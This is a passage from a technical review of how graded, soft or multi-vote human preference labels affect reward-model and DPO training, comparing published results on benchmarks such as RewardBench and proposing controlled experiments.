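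*Learning with Confidence* (2024) found a similar crossover in simulations. Noisy soft labels helped with small samples, but hard labels became more useful as the sample grew. However, the simulated hard labels were free of noise, an advantage that real votes don't have.

Squared error also penalizes any wrong probability. If a developer only needs to know which response is better, a bias that moves the average label from 70% to 80% does no harm. The bias changes the winner only when it moves the average across 50%, for example from 45% to 55%.

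### What counts as an effective label

If the reward model learned about each comparison separately, $n$ would be 1 with one vote per comparison, and soft labels would easily do better in this example. But a reward model uses one scoring function for every response, so it combines evidence from many comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that sharing one function forces the scores to be consistent. If the gap between A and B is 1 and the gap between B and C is 0.5, the gap between A and C has to be 1.5, even if nobody has compared A and C.

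The effective number of labels is roughly the number of independent votes that inform the same part of the scoring function. Suppose that in 2,000 comparisons, the main difference between the two answers is that one is a list and the other is a paragraph. The model can learn how much raters like lists from all 2,000 votes, far more than the crossover of 19. Overconfident labels would then give it a precise but inflated estimate of that preference. A subtle error in a tax calculation might appear in only three comparisons, and there the extra information in a soft label could outweigh the bias.

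Votes from the same rater count for less, since one person's tastes affect all of them. If each rater supplies $k$ votes and any two of those votes have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number is approximately

$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With 200 votes from ten raters and a correlation of 0.1, this is about 69. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 30.

Pooling also reduces bias if raters overstate their confidence on some comparisons and understate it on others, because the errors partly cancel. The hard-easy effect could produce this pattern in a mix of hard and easy prompts. Errors from a shared cue, such as length or a confident tone, don't cancel, and such cues are the features that a reward model can most easily detect across thousands of comparisons.

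A developer can't directly observe how many comparisons a neural network has combined, so they have to find the crossover by experiment. One way is to train two reward models at each of several sample sizes, such as 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 comparisons, one on hard labels and one on soft labels. The developer would then measure the cross-entropy of each model's probabilities on held-out votes, separately for common and rare kinds of prompt. If the hard-label model overtakes the soft-label model as the sample grows, shared bias is a likely cause, and the developer could test this by correcting the soft labels and training again.

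## Has training on graded labels produced better models?

Models trained on graded labels have often done better than models trained on hard labels from the same comparisons, usually by a few points on a benchmark, but some ways of using the grades have made models worse. None of the experiments below shows that a gain came from calibrated labels. The experiments with human labels used the raters' reported preference strengths without correcting them, and the experiments with accurate probabilities took them from a model.

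### Human strengths in reward models

Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2 to compare loss functions. They trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 6,766 comparisons, tuning the learning rate separately for each loss. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have one better and one worse response. The overall score is the average accuracy across four categories.

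| Use of strength | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (hard labels) | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin of 1, 2 or 3 | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Weight of 1, 2 or 3 | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

Weighting by strength raised the overall score by 1.2 points, and margins made no overall difference. If every prompt counted equally, 1.2 points would be about 36 prompts. Each method has only one score, so we can't tell how much the scores would change with retraining.

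The raters' separate helpfulness ratings were at least as useful as the preference strengths. A model trained only to predict the ratings scored 93.0. Further training it on the comparisons gave 92.7 with hard labels, 93.0 with margins and 93.7 with weights, so only the weights improved the score.

RewardBench is now saturated. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues' best model led more than 140 others with a score of 94.1, but a competitor had 93.8. Some of the remaining errors also depend on who supplied the correct answers. On hard chat prompts, the best model was within about 2 points of that competitor where humans had supplied them, but 11 to 19 points behind it where GPT-4 had. So a one-point difference near the top of this benchmark is weak evidence of a better reward model.

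The advantage of weighting almost disappeared when Wang and colleagues trained the language model itself with DPO. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges responses, the trained model scored 40.4 with hard labels, 41.1 with margins and 41.0 with weights, with standard errors of about 1.7. On Arena Hard, a similar test with harder prompts, all three versions scored between 52.6 and 52.9, below the model's 55.7 before training. The choice of algorithm mattered far more. Two reinforcement-learning methods that used the same reward model scored 58.6 and 85.0 on Arena Hard.

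These results also say little about one rater's stated strength, because each HelpSteer2 strength is an average of filtered votes.

### Learned cutpoints

Afsharrad and colleagues compared their learned cutpoints with three simpler ways of using preference strength, on two datasets and three base models. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy (%) for the version in which labels for A and B have matching cutpoints.

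| Data and base model | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Learned cutpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama 8B | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr 7B | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama 8B | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral 7B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr 7B | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
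| Average | 75.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 78.5 |

Learned cutpoints scored best in three of the six settings, and in four of six on a second benchmark, RM-Bench. The order of the other methods varied between settings. For example, soft labels came last with Llama on HelpSteer2 and first with Zephyr on the same data.

Much of this variation may be chance, since each score comes from a single training run. A separate test by Afsharrad and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. They moved 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the HelpSteer2 strength labels one level up or down at random, so "slightly better" became "better" or a tie, but never a preference for the other response. The RewardBench scores were 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original labels. These five scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the shifts made no difference, that spread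 is due to chance, and two runs of equally good methods would typically differ by about 2 points.

Most gaps within a row of the table are therefore hard to interpret. The average lead of just under 2 points over weighting is more convincing because it covers six settings. However, that lead comes from the best of the three versions of their method that Afsharrad and colleagues tried. The other two averaged 75.1 and 75.3, below weighting.

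The shift test also suggests that the exact level of each label adds little to RewardBench accuracy. It can't show whether the model needs strengths at all, because moving every label left the winners unchanged and stronger preferences still had higher levels on average.

Soft labels had the lowest average. They depend more on accurate probabilities than the other methods do, and Afsharrad and colleagues call the assigned probabilities arbitrary. Soft labels based on measured agreement might do better.

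The study compares learned cutpoints with hard labels only in an analysis of errors. With Llama and HelpSteer2, the hard-label model made 433 errors on RewardBench and the cutpoint model made 282, a reduction of 35%. This would be a large gain, but 282 errors on 2,985 prompts is 90.6% accuracy, and the table gives 84.3% for the same method, data and base model. The table weights the four categories equally, which could explain some of the difference, or the two figures may come from different checkpoints.

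The errors also became smaller. When the hard-label model preferred the wrong response, it scored that response 3.8 points higher than the right one on average, compared with 0.5 for the cutpoint model. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign of better calibration, but the penalty on large cutpoints keeps all the cutpoint model's scores small, and nothing similar limits the hard-label scores. Dividing every hard-label score by 7.6 would make the hard-label model's errors just as small without changing any rankings. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by the typical gap between its scores for two responses.

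There is better evidence that the cutpoint model learned something about strength. On 448 held-out comparisons, it predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. The best figures for the other methods, with cutpoints fitted after training, were 16% and 49%. But those methods are weak baselines. Always guessing a tie would be exactly right for 22% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons and within one level for 55%.

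### Strength margins in DPO

The largest reported gain from training on human ratings of preference strength comes from Khorasani and colleagues, whose method beat DPO on 68.00% of 400 HelpSteer3 prompts and 65.31% of another 800. The second figure is more reliable because they chose this version of the method after seeing results on the first 400. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 150 updates of 128 comparisons each, so training used at most 19,200 of the 36,299 available comparisons. A reward model, not a person, judged the responses.

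The method changes DPO in three ways. It adds strength margins like those of Llama 2. It divides each response's score by its number of tokens, because DPO adds up a term for every token and length can affect the gap between two responses' scores. It also estimates a scale for each prompt and divides by it, so that a shortfall from the margin counts less on some prompts than on others.

To estimate the scale, Khorasani and colleagues split the prompts into five parts and trained five helper models, leaving out a different part each time. They compared each helper's score gaps on the part left out of its training with the margins implied by the raters' strengths. They used the differences to train a small network to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt alone.

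Related methods in the same experiment help separate the effects of the three changes. One of them, SimPO, also averages over tokens, but it uses one fixed margin for all comparisons and doesn't need a reference copy of the model. All win rates below are against the same DPO model.

| Method | Strengths | Length-normalized | Learned scale | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with strength margins | Yes | No | No | 58.1% | 54.8% |
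| Margins and scale | Yes | No | Yes | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| SimPO | No | Yes | No | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Margins and length normalization | Yes | Yes | No | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| All three changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 68.0% | 65.3% |

Strength margins alone account for only a modest part of the gain. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with them won on 54.8% of the 800 prompts, and a 1-billion-parameter model won on 50.6%. On AlpacaEval, the larger model scored slightly lower with these margins (15.7%) than with plain DPO (16.4%). Strengths had no visible benefit in methods that normalize for length. SimPO, which ignores strengths, did slightly worse than margins with length normalization on the 400 prompts and slightly better on the 800.

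The learned scale made the biggest difference, but only when combined with length normalization, where it added 6 points on the first set of prompts and almost 9 on the second. In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, the model with the learned scale beat the one without it 57.7% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%).

The strengths could still play a larger role, because the network learns its scale by comparing score gaps with strength margins. Measuring their full contribution would require a run that keeps length normalization and the learned scale but gives every comparison the same margin, both when fitting the scale and when training the final model. Khorasani and colleagues report no such run.

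A scale can also help without measuring what its designers intended. In an earlier version for the smaller model, networks predicted how much raters' votes on each comparison varied. Their predictions correlated at only 0.015 with the actual variation. Even so, the resulting model beat DPO on 54.4% of the 800 prompts, compared with 50.6% for strength margins alone. Chance may explain some of that difference, and the gain is not good evidence that the scale captured disagreement among raters.

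One of the competing methods turned the three strength levels into soft labels. With the larger model, its win rates against DPO were 48.9% and 45.8%, so it did no better than hard labels. Khorasani and colleagues tried four conversions for this method on separate prompts, and the most extreme one worked best. It turned the three levels into about 90%, 99% and 99.9%, which are nearly hard labels. One reason may be that the filtered HelpSteer votes nearly always agree, so soft labels can add little.

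### Labels simulated by a model

Soft labels have clearer successes when a model supplies the probabilities. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* asked Google's PaLM 2-L model which of two responses was better. The researchers averaged the probability it gave each answer over both orders of presentation, then used these averages to train a smaller PaLM 2 model in three ways. The hard labels marked the response with the higher probability as the winner, so the winners were the same for all three methods.

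PaLM 2-L also judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's response to one that PaLM 2-L had written.

| Task | Comparisons | Hard labels | Soft labels, cross-entropy | Soft labels, geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 93,000 | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful conversation | 44,000 | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless conversation | 42,000 | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
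| Everyday plans | 60,000 | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans without labels of 80% or more | 30,000 | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plans with mostly low-confidence labels | 27,000 | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Geometric averaging beat hard labels by 1.5 to 2.7 points on every task. Cross-entropy was worse than hard labels on five of the six tasks, and 16 points worse on one. Yet the cross-entropy model was the most accurate on average at predicting which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. The hard-label model was 94% accurate on pairs like those in training, but only 62% and 66% accurate when one of the plans came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Training on accurate soft labels can therefore make a model better at predicting preferences but worse at generating text.

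The experiment needed many uncertain labels. In the original summary and conversation datasets, most of PaLM 2-L's probabilities were above 95%, so the researchers created new pairs of responses that were harder to choose between.

Simulated labels also helped with reward models. Liu and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to label about 80,000 comparisons at four levels of detail. They trained two small models on each set of labels, with five runs per combination.

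| Labels | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, RewardBench | Llama 1B, similar data | Gemma 2B, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 94.0% |

Most of the gain on RewardBench came from adding a middle level. Going from three levels to five raised Llama's score by less than a point and Gemma's hardly at all. On held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data, the number of levels made almost no difference.

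Part of the RewardBench gain may come from copying a strong model more closely. The model that supplied the labels ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, and more detailed labels passed on more of what it had learned. Human raters' grades might not contain comparable information.

Neither experiment tests whether human confidence is calibrated. In the PaLM experiment, the model that set the labels also judged the results, so a label of 80% was the judge's own probability. Liu and colleagues generated labels that were right on average. Neither experiment had raters who all overestimated the appeal of a long list of citations, or raters who used "much better" more freely than their colleagues.

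Researchers could easily add such errors to the simulations. They could double the log-odds of every label, turning 70% into 84% and 90% into 99%, and see how much of the gain remained. They could also raise the labels only for longer responses, to imitate a bias that all raters share. These tests would show how accurate human labels have to be before they are worth using as probabilities.

### Discarding uncertain comparisons

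A developer can also use grades to decide which comparisons to keep. Removing those that raters were less confident about can make a reward model worse, as Stiennon and colleagues found.

In a 2023 study of summarization, Sian Gooding and Hassan Mansoor found a similar result for agreement between raters. Reward models trained on comparisons with a mixture of agreement levels were more accurate than those trained only on high-agreement comparisons, and the summaries written with their help also improved.

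Weak labels can be worth keeping simply because they are right more often than not. Suppose that the accuracies of Llama 2's helpfulness model, 80.7% for "significantly better" labels and 60.9% for "slightly better" ones, are the chances that each label names the truly better response. The information in a label then grows roughly with the square of its distance from 50%, so a strong label is worth about

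$$\left(\frac{80.7-50}{60.9-50}\right)^2 \approx 8$$

weak ones. A developer with thousands of weak labels would still lose a useful amount of information by throwing them away.

Comparisons on which everyone agrees may also be too easy. The better response often wins for an obvious reason, so a reward model trained only on such pairs may never learn to tell which of two good responses is better. It will need to do this later, when the language model being trained writes mostly good responses.

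This evidence comes from summarization, and the best cutoff could differ for other tasks. If many weak labels reflect reading order or guessing, removing them could help. A developer can test this by training one reward model on all the data, one on the half with the stronger labels and one on a random half. The random half separates the effect of removing weak labels from the effect of having less data.

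### Do the gains need calibrated labels?

Most of the successful methods need labels in roughly the right order but don't need accurate probabilities.

| Use of the grade | Result compared with hard labels | What the grades have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Worse in summarization when weak labels were removed | Order |
| Weight | 1.2 points better on RewardBench | Order and rough ratios |
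| Margin | No change on RewardBench; 50.6% and 54.8% wins over DPO | Order and rough spacing |
| Learned cutpoints | 35% fewer errors in one comparison | Order, with words used consistently |
| Geometric averaging | 1.5 to 2.7 points better with simulated labels | Order and rough distance from 50% |
| Cross-entropy in reward models | 3.5 to 4.3 points better with five simulated levels | Accurate probabilities |
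| Cross-entropy in DPO | From 16 points worse to slightly better with simulated labels | Accurate probabilities |

The weights of 1, 2 and 3 may have worked partly because they were close to the right ratios. The best weights for combining independent votes of known accuracy are the log-odds that each vote is right. In Meta's helpfulness data, the log-odds are in a ratio of about 1 to 1.6 to 3.2. If raters exaggerated every preference by the same factor, these ratios wouldn't change.

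Margins are more sensitive to the exact numbers. Khorasani and colleagues tested margins with a learned scale on HelpSteer2. With the standard margins, their smaller model had a 60.3% win rate against DPO, but this fell to about 54% when they halved all the margins or increased them by half. With only 224 prompts, each figure is uncertain by more than 6 points, so the differences could be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, a developer can tune the overall size of the margins, but errors that differ between raters or kinds of prompt are harder to remove.

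Cross-entropy is the loss that most needs calibrated labels, and in these experiments it produced gains only with simulated ones. When soft labels came from human ratings of preference strength, they had the lowest average in the comparison with learned cutpoints and did not beat DPO on HelpSteer3. In both cases, the researchers did not base the probabilities on how often raters agreed.

### The missing control

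To find out whether calibration matters, researchers would have to train on the same comparisons and winners while changing only the grades.

| Version | Grade attached to each winner |
|---|---|
| Hard | None |
| Raw | The rater's own strength, converted to a fixed probability |
| Recalibrated | The agreement rate measured for that strength |
| Shuffled | The strength that the same rater gave to some other comparison |

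If shuffled grades do as well as raw ones, the gain comes from softer targets and not from what raters reported. This is plausible, because labels that carried no information about the picture improved the image classifiers in CIFAR-10S. If raw grades beat shuffled ones, the preference strengths that raters reported contain useful information. If recalibrated grades also beat raw ones, more accurate probabilities help further.

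If raters are overconfident, recalibration will also make their labels softer on average, so the researchers should shuffle the recalibrated labels as well. Otherwise they might credit calibration with a gain that any softer labels would have produced.

Cross-entropy is the best loss for this test because it uses the probabilities directly. Learned cutpoints would hide most of the effect, since they adjust to whatever the levels mean.

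MultiPref would be suitable data because its votes are unfiltered. The researchers could train on one vote per comparison, as most developers would have to, and set aside 1,500 comparisons to measure agreement and another 1,500 for testing. The main result should be each reward model's accuracy and cross-entropy on the held-out votes. They could then use each reward model to train a language model, because the PaLM results show that better predictions don't guarantee better writing.

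One run of each version wouldn't be enough to compare them. If scores vary between runs by about 1.5 points, as they seem to on RewardBench, it would take about 9 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and about 36 for a 1-point difference.

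## When is a second vote, a response time or a model's estimate the better source?

Developers can estimate how strong a preference is without asking raters to state it. They can have several raters vote on the same comparison, record how long each rater takes, or use a model to estimate how people would split. Kaufmann and colleagues tested agreement, response time and stated strength on the same data with the same training method.

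### Training on the order of strengths

Their method, ResponseRank, compares strengths only within groups such as one rater's work. It sorts each group from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the score gaps to follow that order. Suppose a group has two comparisons, with a gap of $s_1$ between winner and loser in the stronger one and $s_2$ in the weaker one. The model's probability for this order is

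$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. Gaps of 2 and 1 give a probability of 49%. Swapping them lowers it to 22%, although the model still predicts both winners correctly. Training maximizes this probability, so it rewards getting both the winners and the order of strengths right.

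When a group has only one comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability, so a developer can keep comparisons that have no signal of preference strength.

### Results on MultiPref

Kaufmann and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on about 7,800 MultiPref comparisons. To imitate ordinary preference data, they used the choice of one of the four raters, picked at random for each comparison, and dropped ties. They tested the models on RewardBench 2 and repeated each experiment 30 times.

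To measure agreement, they scored a clear preference as 1, a slight one as 0.5 and a tie as 0, then subtracted one response's total from the other's and divided by four. They compared stated preference strengths only between judgments by the same rater, and response times only when those judgments were also on texts of similar length.

| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 score | Difference from Bradley–Terry |
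|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |
| Response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |

The spread between runs implies a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 4.3 points for the gain from agreement. The interval for stated strength is about −0.9 to 2.1 points, so that gain could be zero (p = 0.414).

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that self-reported strengths are noisy, and point out that MultiPref raters had only two levels to choose from, "slight" and "clear". With two levels, a ranking can only group one "clear" preference with one "slight" preference from the same rater. Raters chose "slight" more often, so a third of the comparisons had no partner and contributed no information about strength. Agreement takes more values, so its groups averaged 4.6 comparisons. When the researchers limited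 groups to two, agreement still beat Bradley–Terry, but by less.

The random order is close to the shuffled control that studies of graded labels usually lack. Stated strength beat the random order by 5.5 points, so the raters' answers contain information. The random order isn't an exact shuffled control, because it didn't leave a third of the comparisons without a partner.

"Agreement" here also includes the raters' grades. Four slight preferences for the same response score 0.5, as do three clear preferences for one response and one for the other. Changing the value of a slight preference to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference, which suggests that the votes matter more than the grades.

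### The same votes as soft labels

Kaufmann and colleagues also turned the agreement scores into soft labels for the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The gain on RewardBench 2 fell from 3.0 points to 0.5 (p = 0.314). They conclude that soft labels can be hard to use well, but the small gain may be partly due to how they converted the votes.

Suppose three raters clearly prefer A and one clearly prefers B. The agreement score is 0.5, and the conversion gives a label of 75% to whichever response the sampled rater chose. Averaged over the four raters who might be sampled, A's label is

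$$0.75\times 0.75+0.25\times 0.25 \approx 63\%,$$

although 75% of the raters prefer it. The label discounts for disagreement twice. A second conversion used the average opinion of all four raters, which avoids this problem, but it still counted slight preferences as half. Four raters who all slightly prefer A would then give it 75% instead of 100%. This version scored 0.4 points below Bradley–Terry (p = 0.694). Neither test used the plain share of raters who preferred A, so soft labels made from vote shares could still do better.

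### Why response time can reveal strength

People usually decide faster when one option is much better. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard account of this, the drift-diffusion model. A rater's leaning starts at zero and drifts toward the better response at a speed equal to the score gap $\Delta$, with random noise along the way. The rater decides when the leaning reaches ½ or −½. The chance of choosing the better response is then $\sigma(\Delta)$, exactly as in Bradley–Terry, and the average decision time is

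$$\frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta}.$$

| Score gap | Raters who choose the better response | Average time, relative to a toss-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 48% |

Response times are most useful where votes are least informative. As the gap grows from 3 to 4, the vote share rises by only 3 points, but the average response time falls by a fifth. A single response time is still weak evidence, since the standard deviation of response times on a toss-up is 82% of their average.

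The model covers only the decision itself, but the recorded time for MultiPref also includes reporting preference strengths, judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and giving reasons. Suppose decision times vary with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, while the time spent reading and filling in the form varies independently with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The total time would then have a correlation of only 0.05 with the decision time.

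In MultiPref, response time correlated at 0.47 with text length within a rater's work, but at only −0.08 with how strongly the four raters agreed. Part of the latter correlation arose because raters disagreed slightly more about long texts, and it weakened to −0.05 among texts of similar length.

Differences between raters can also make response times less reliable. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated drift-diffusion decisions from groups with very different speeds. Bradley–Terry, which used no response times, was 76.3% accurate. ResponseRank was 77.7% accurate when it compared times within each group, but 69.9% accurate when it ignored the groups. So even when times reflected preference strength, using them helped only slightly, and mixing fast and slow raters lowered accuracy by more than that gain. Real raters may also answer quickly because they are careless.

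A developer who wants to use response times should ask raters for their choice before any other question and record the time of the first click. This requires nothing extra, but the recorded time would still include reading time, and no result here shows that it would be good enough to train on.

### What extra votes buy

If 75% of people prefer a response, the share observed among four raters has a standard error of

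$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{4}}\approx 22 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The four raters will be unanimous for that response 32% of the time, split evenly 21% of the time, and favor the other response 5% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 75 votes.

To compare votes with a recalibrated grade, take the earlier example of 300 judgments, and let the reference be another rater's vote. Raters agree 67% of the time overall, and 58%, 66% or 78% of the time depending on the stated confidence. An agreement rate of $a$ implies a correlation between two raters' votes of $\rho = 2a-1$, here 0.35. If the true shares follow a beta distribution, the best estimate from $n$ votes has an expected squared error of

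$$\frac{\rho(1-\rho)}{4\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}.$$

A recalibrated grade lowers the squared error for one vote by the resolution of the grades, which is 0.007 in this example. The table uses the earlier figures for rater time, which are three minutes for reading and 6.4 seconds for the confidence question.

| Information about a comparison | Typical error in the estimated share | Rater time |
|---|---|---|
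| One vote | 24 points | 180 seconds |
| One vote with a recalibrated grade | 22 points | 186 seconds |
| Two votes | 21 points | 360 seconds |
| Four votes | 17 points | 720 seconds |

The confidence grade reduces squared error as much as 0.39 of an extra vote would, and it takes about 4% as long as a vote. Fitting the calibration map would take roughly 1,000 checks, which adds another 5% on a project with 20,000 comparisons. If the grades were less informative, with agreement of 63%, 67% and 72% at the three levels, each would be worth 0.07 of a vote, slightly less than the time needed for the grade and the checks together. A developer can therefore decide whether to collect grades by measuring how far agreement rises from the lowest confidence level to the highest.

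### More votes or more comparisons?

Extra votes on one comparison also use up budget that could buy first votes on new comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that each annotated pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes. At those prices, one vote on each of 10,000 comparisons costs $1,000 to $7,000, and four votes on each cost $4,000 to $28,000.

Kaufmann and colleagues found that ResponseRank with agreement needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match Bradley–Terry. But it used four votes on each, so it needed about 2.8 times as many votes. Their results for smaller training sets allow a comparison at equal numbers of votes:

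| Votes, approximately | One vote each, Bradley–Terry | Four votes each, agreement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3,100 | 43.4 | 30.0 |
| 6,300 | 51.6 | 37.7 |

A model trained with one vote per comparison scored about 14 points higher on RewardBench 2 than one trained on a quarter as many comparisons with four votes each. Some of that difference may come from training time, because the smaller sets gave the model fewer updates. The agreement method also took each winner from a single rater, whereas a developer who had paid for four votes could use the majority. Even so, the gap is much larger than the 3 points that agreement adds on the same set of comparisons.

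*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) directly measured how much each additional vote helps predict another rater's emotion label. On three datasets of conversations, the first vote lowered the prediction loss by 0.58, 0.58 and 0.18, and the second lowered it by a further 0.22, 0.18 and 0.07, less than 40% as much each time. Emotion labels have more than two categories, so the ratio for preferences may differ.

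More comparisons don't help if their labels are poor. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found almost no improvement from adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small curated set.

In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained hate-speech classifiers on soft labels built from at most five votes per text. These classifiers were slightly better calibrated than ones trained on majority labels and about as accurate, but they were still too confident on many texts that had divided the raters.

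*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) studied how many votes are enough, using about 3,100 sentence pairs with 100 votes each. The classifiers predicted whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

| Training labels | Mismatch with human votes | Correlation with human disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.226 | 0.49 |
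| Majority vote, best uniform softening for each measure | 0.175 | 0.49 |
| Shares of 100 votes | 0.136 | 0.64 |

Softening every label by the same amount, which needs no extra votes, achieved more than half of the reduction in mismatch but did not help the classifier identify which pairs divide people. About 10 votes per pair gave most of the improvement in mismatch, but the correlation with disagreement kept improving until 20 to 50. Kohli expects the exact numbers to vary between tasks. A developer who needs a model to recognize divisive prompts may therefore need far more than the usual three to five votes, at least on some of the data.

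Fitting a calibration map and testing the finished model still require multiple votes per comparison. Multiple votes also make more sense for training when comparisons are scarce, for example because specialists have to write the prompts. For ordinary data, three versions could be compared fairly using MultiPref, without collecting anything new: one vote on every comparison, one vote plus a recalibrated grade, and four votes on a quarter of the comparisons, all with equal training time. Kaufmann and colleagues' results varied enough between runs that detecting a 2-point difference on RewardBench 2 would take about 30 runs of each version.

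### Judges that predict how people split

Using a model to estimate the share of people who prefer each response costs much less than having a panel vote. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to read two responses and output the probability that the second is better. They rewarded each answer with a proper scoring rule, so a model maximizes its expected reward by outputting the true share, even if it sees only one vote per comparison. One version used the Brier score, and another used the logarithmic score with probabilities kept between 0.1% and 99.9%.

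They compared these models with others trained to match the vote shares from ten votes per comparison. Both approaches used 50,000 votes. The first used one vote on each of 50,000 comparisons, and the second used ten votes on each of 5,000.

| Method | Comparisons × votes | Squared error, Gemma 9B | Squared error, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from output probabilities | None | 0.116 | 0.178 |
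| Untrained, with temperature scaling | Calibration set | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Imitation | 5,000 × 10 | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Brier reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Logarithmic reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.093 | 0.119 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a budget is better spent on many comparisons with one vote each than on fewer comparisons with ten votes each. The Brier results fit that conclusion, but the training method changed along with the data. With the logarithmic reward, single votes had a small advantage for Gemma and a disadvantage for Qwen. Using the Brier reward on both datasets would test the effect of the data alone.

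Temperature scaling alone achieved 81% of the Brier reward's improvement for Gemma and 68% for Qwen. A developer could try it first.

The votes in this experiment came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model playing randomly chosen personas, rather than from people. Gemini also supplied the ten votes per comparison for the main test, so the results measure how well a small model predicts the variation in a larger model's votes. If Gemini's personas agree more than real people do, the trained judges will be overconfident about people.

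Even by this standard, the predictions were rough, with a squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of 28 points. Random variation in the ten-vote shares explains some of that, but without it the typical error would still be at least 23 points, similar to the standard error of a share estimated from four votes on a 75–25 split. Unlike the errors of independent votes, a judge's errors may also follow a cue such as length, and asking the same judge again won't remove them.

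Li and colleagues tested their judges on 1,000 comparisons that three people had each labelled. The Gemma judge with the Brier reward matched the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. These agreement rates don't show whether 70% of people agree with the judge when it reports 70% confidence, but the three individual votes could be used to check this.

### Selecting comparisons by a weak model's confidence

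Researchers can also use a model's confidence to choose which comparisons to train on. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained small reward models on 30% of a human-labelled dataset and used them to label the rest. They then trained larger models with DPO on the comparisons where the small model's scores for the two responses were furthest apart.

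The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's response higher than a response from the same model before preference training, averaged over three helpfulness and harmlessness datasets.

| Small and large model | Human labels | All small-model labels | Most confident 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125M and 1.3B | 65.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen, 0.5B and 7B | 60.4% | 60.8% | 66.9% |

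The small models matched the recorded human preference 63% to 69% of the time on these data. That may be not far below the rate at which human raters agree with one another, which is about 73% in some other datasets. Each small model also applies the same standard to every comparison, which makes its labels easier to learn.

The experiment doesn't show that the small model's labels are better than human ones, because the human-label version used no selection. Training on the human labels for the same 30% of comparisons would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of selection. Each figure also comes from one training run, and a reward model judged the results. On UltraFeedback, another dataset in the study, the "human" labels came from GPT-4.

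Selecting the most confident comparisons seems to conflict with the summarization studies, in which removing weak or disputed labels made reward models worse. The results may differ because a small model's least confident labels are close to random, while a human's "slightly better" is right more often. Afzali and colleagues also tried keeping every comparison and multiplying its loss by $2p-1$, where $p$ is the small model's probability for its chosen winner. This weighting averaged 72.3% across six settings, compared with 68.5% for keeping only the most confident 30%. Geometric averaging applies the same factor to the score gap instead of the loss.

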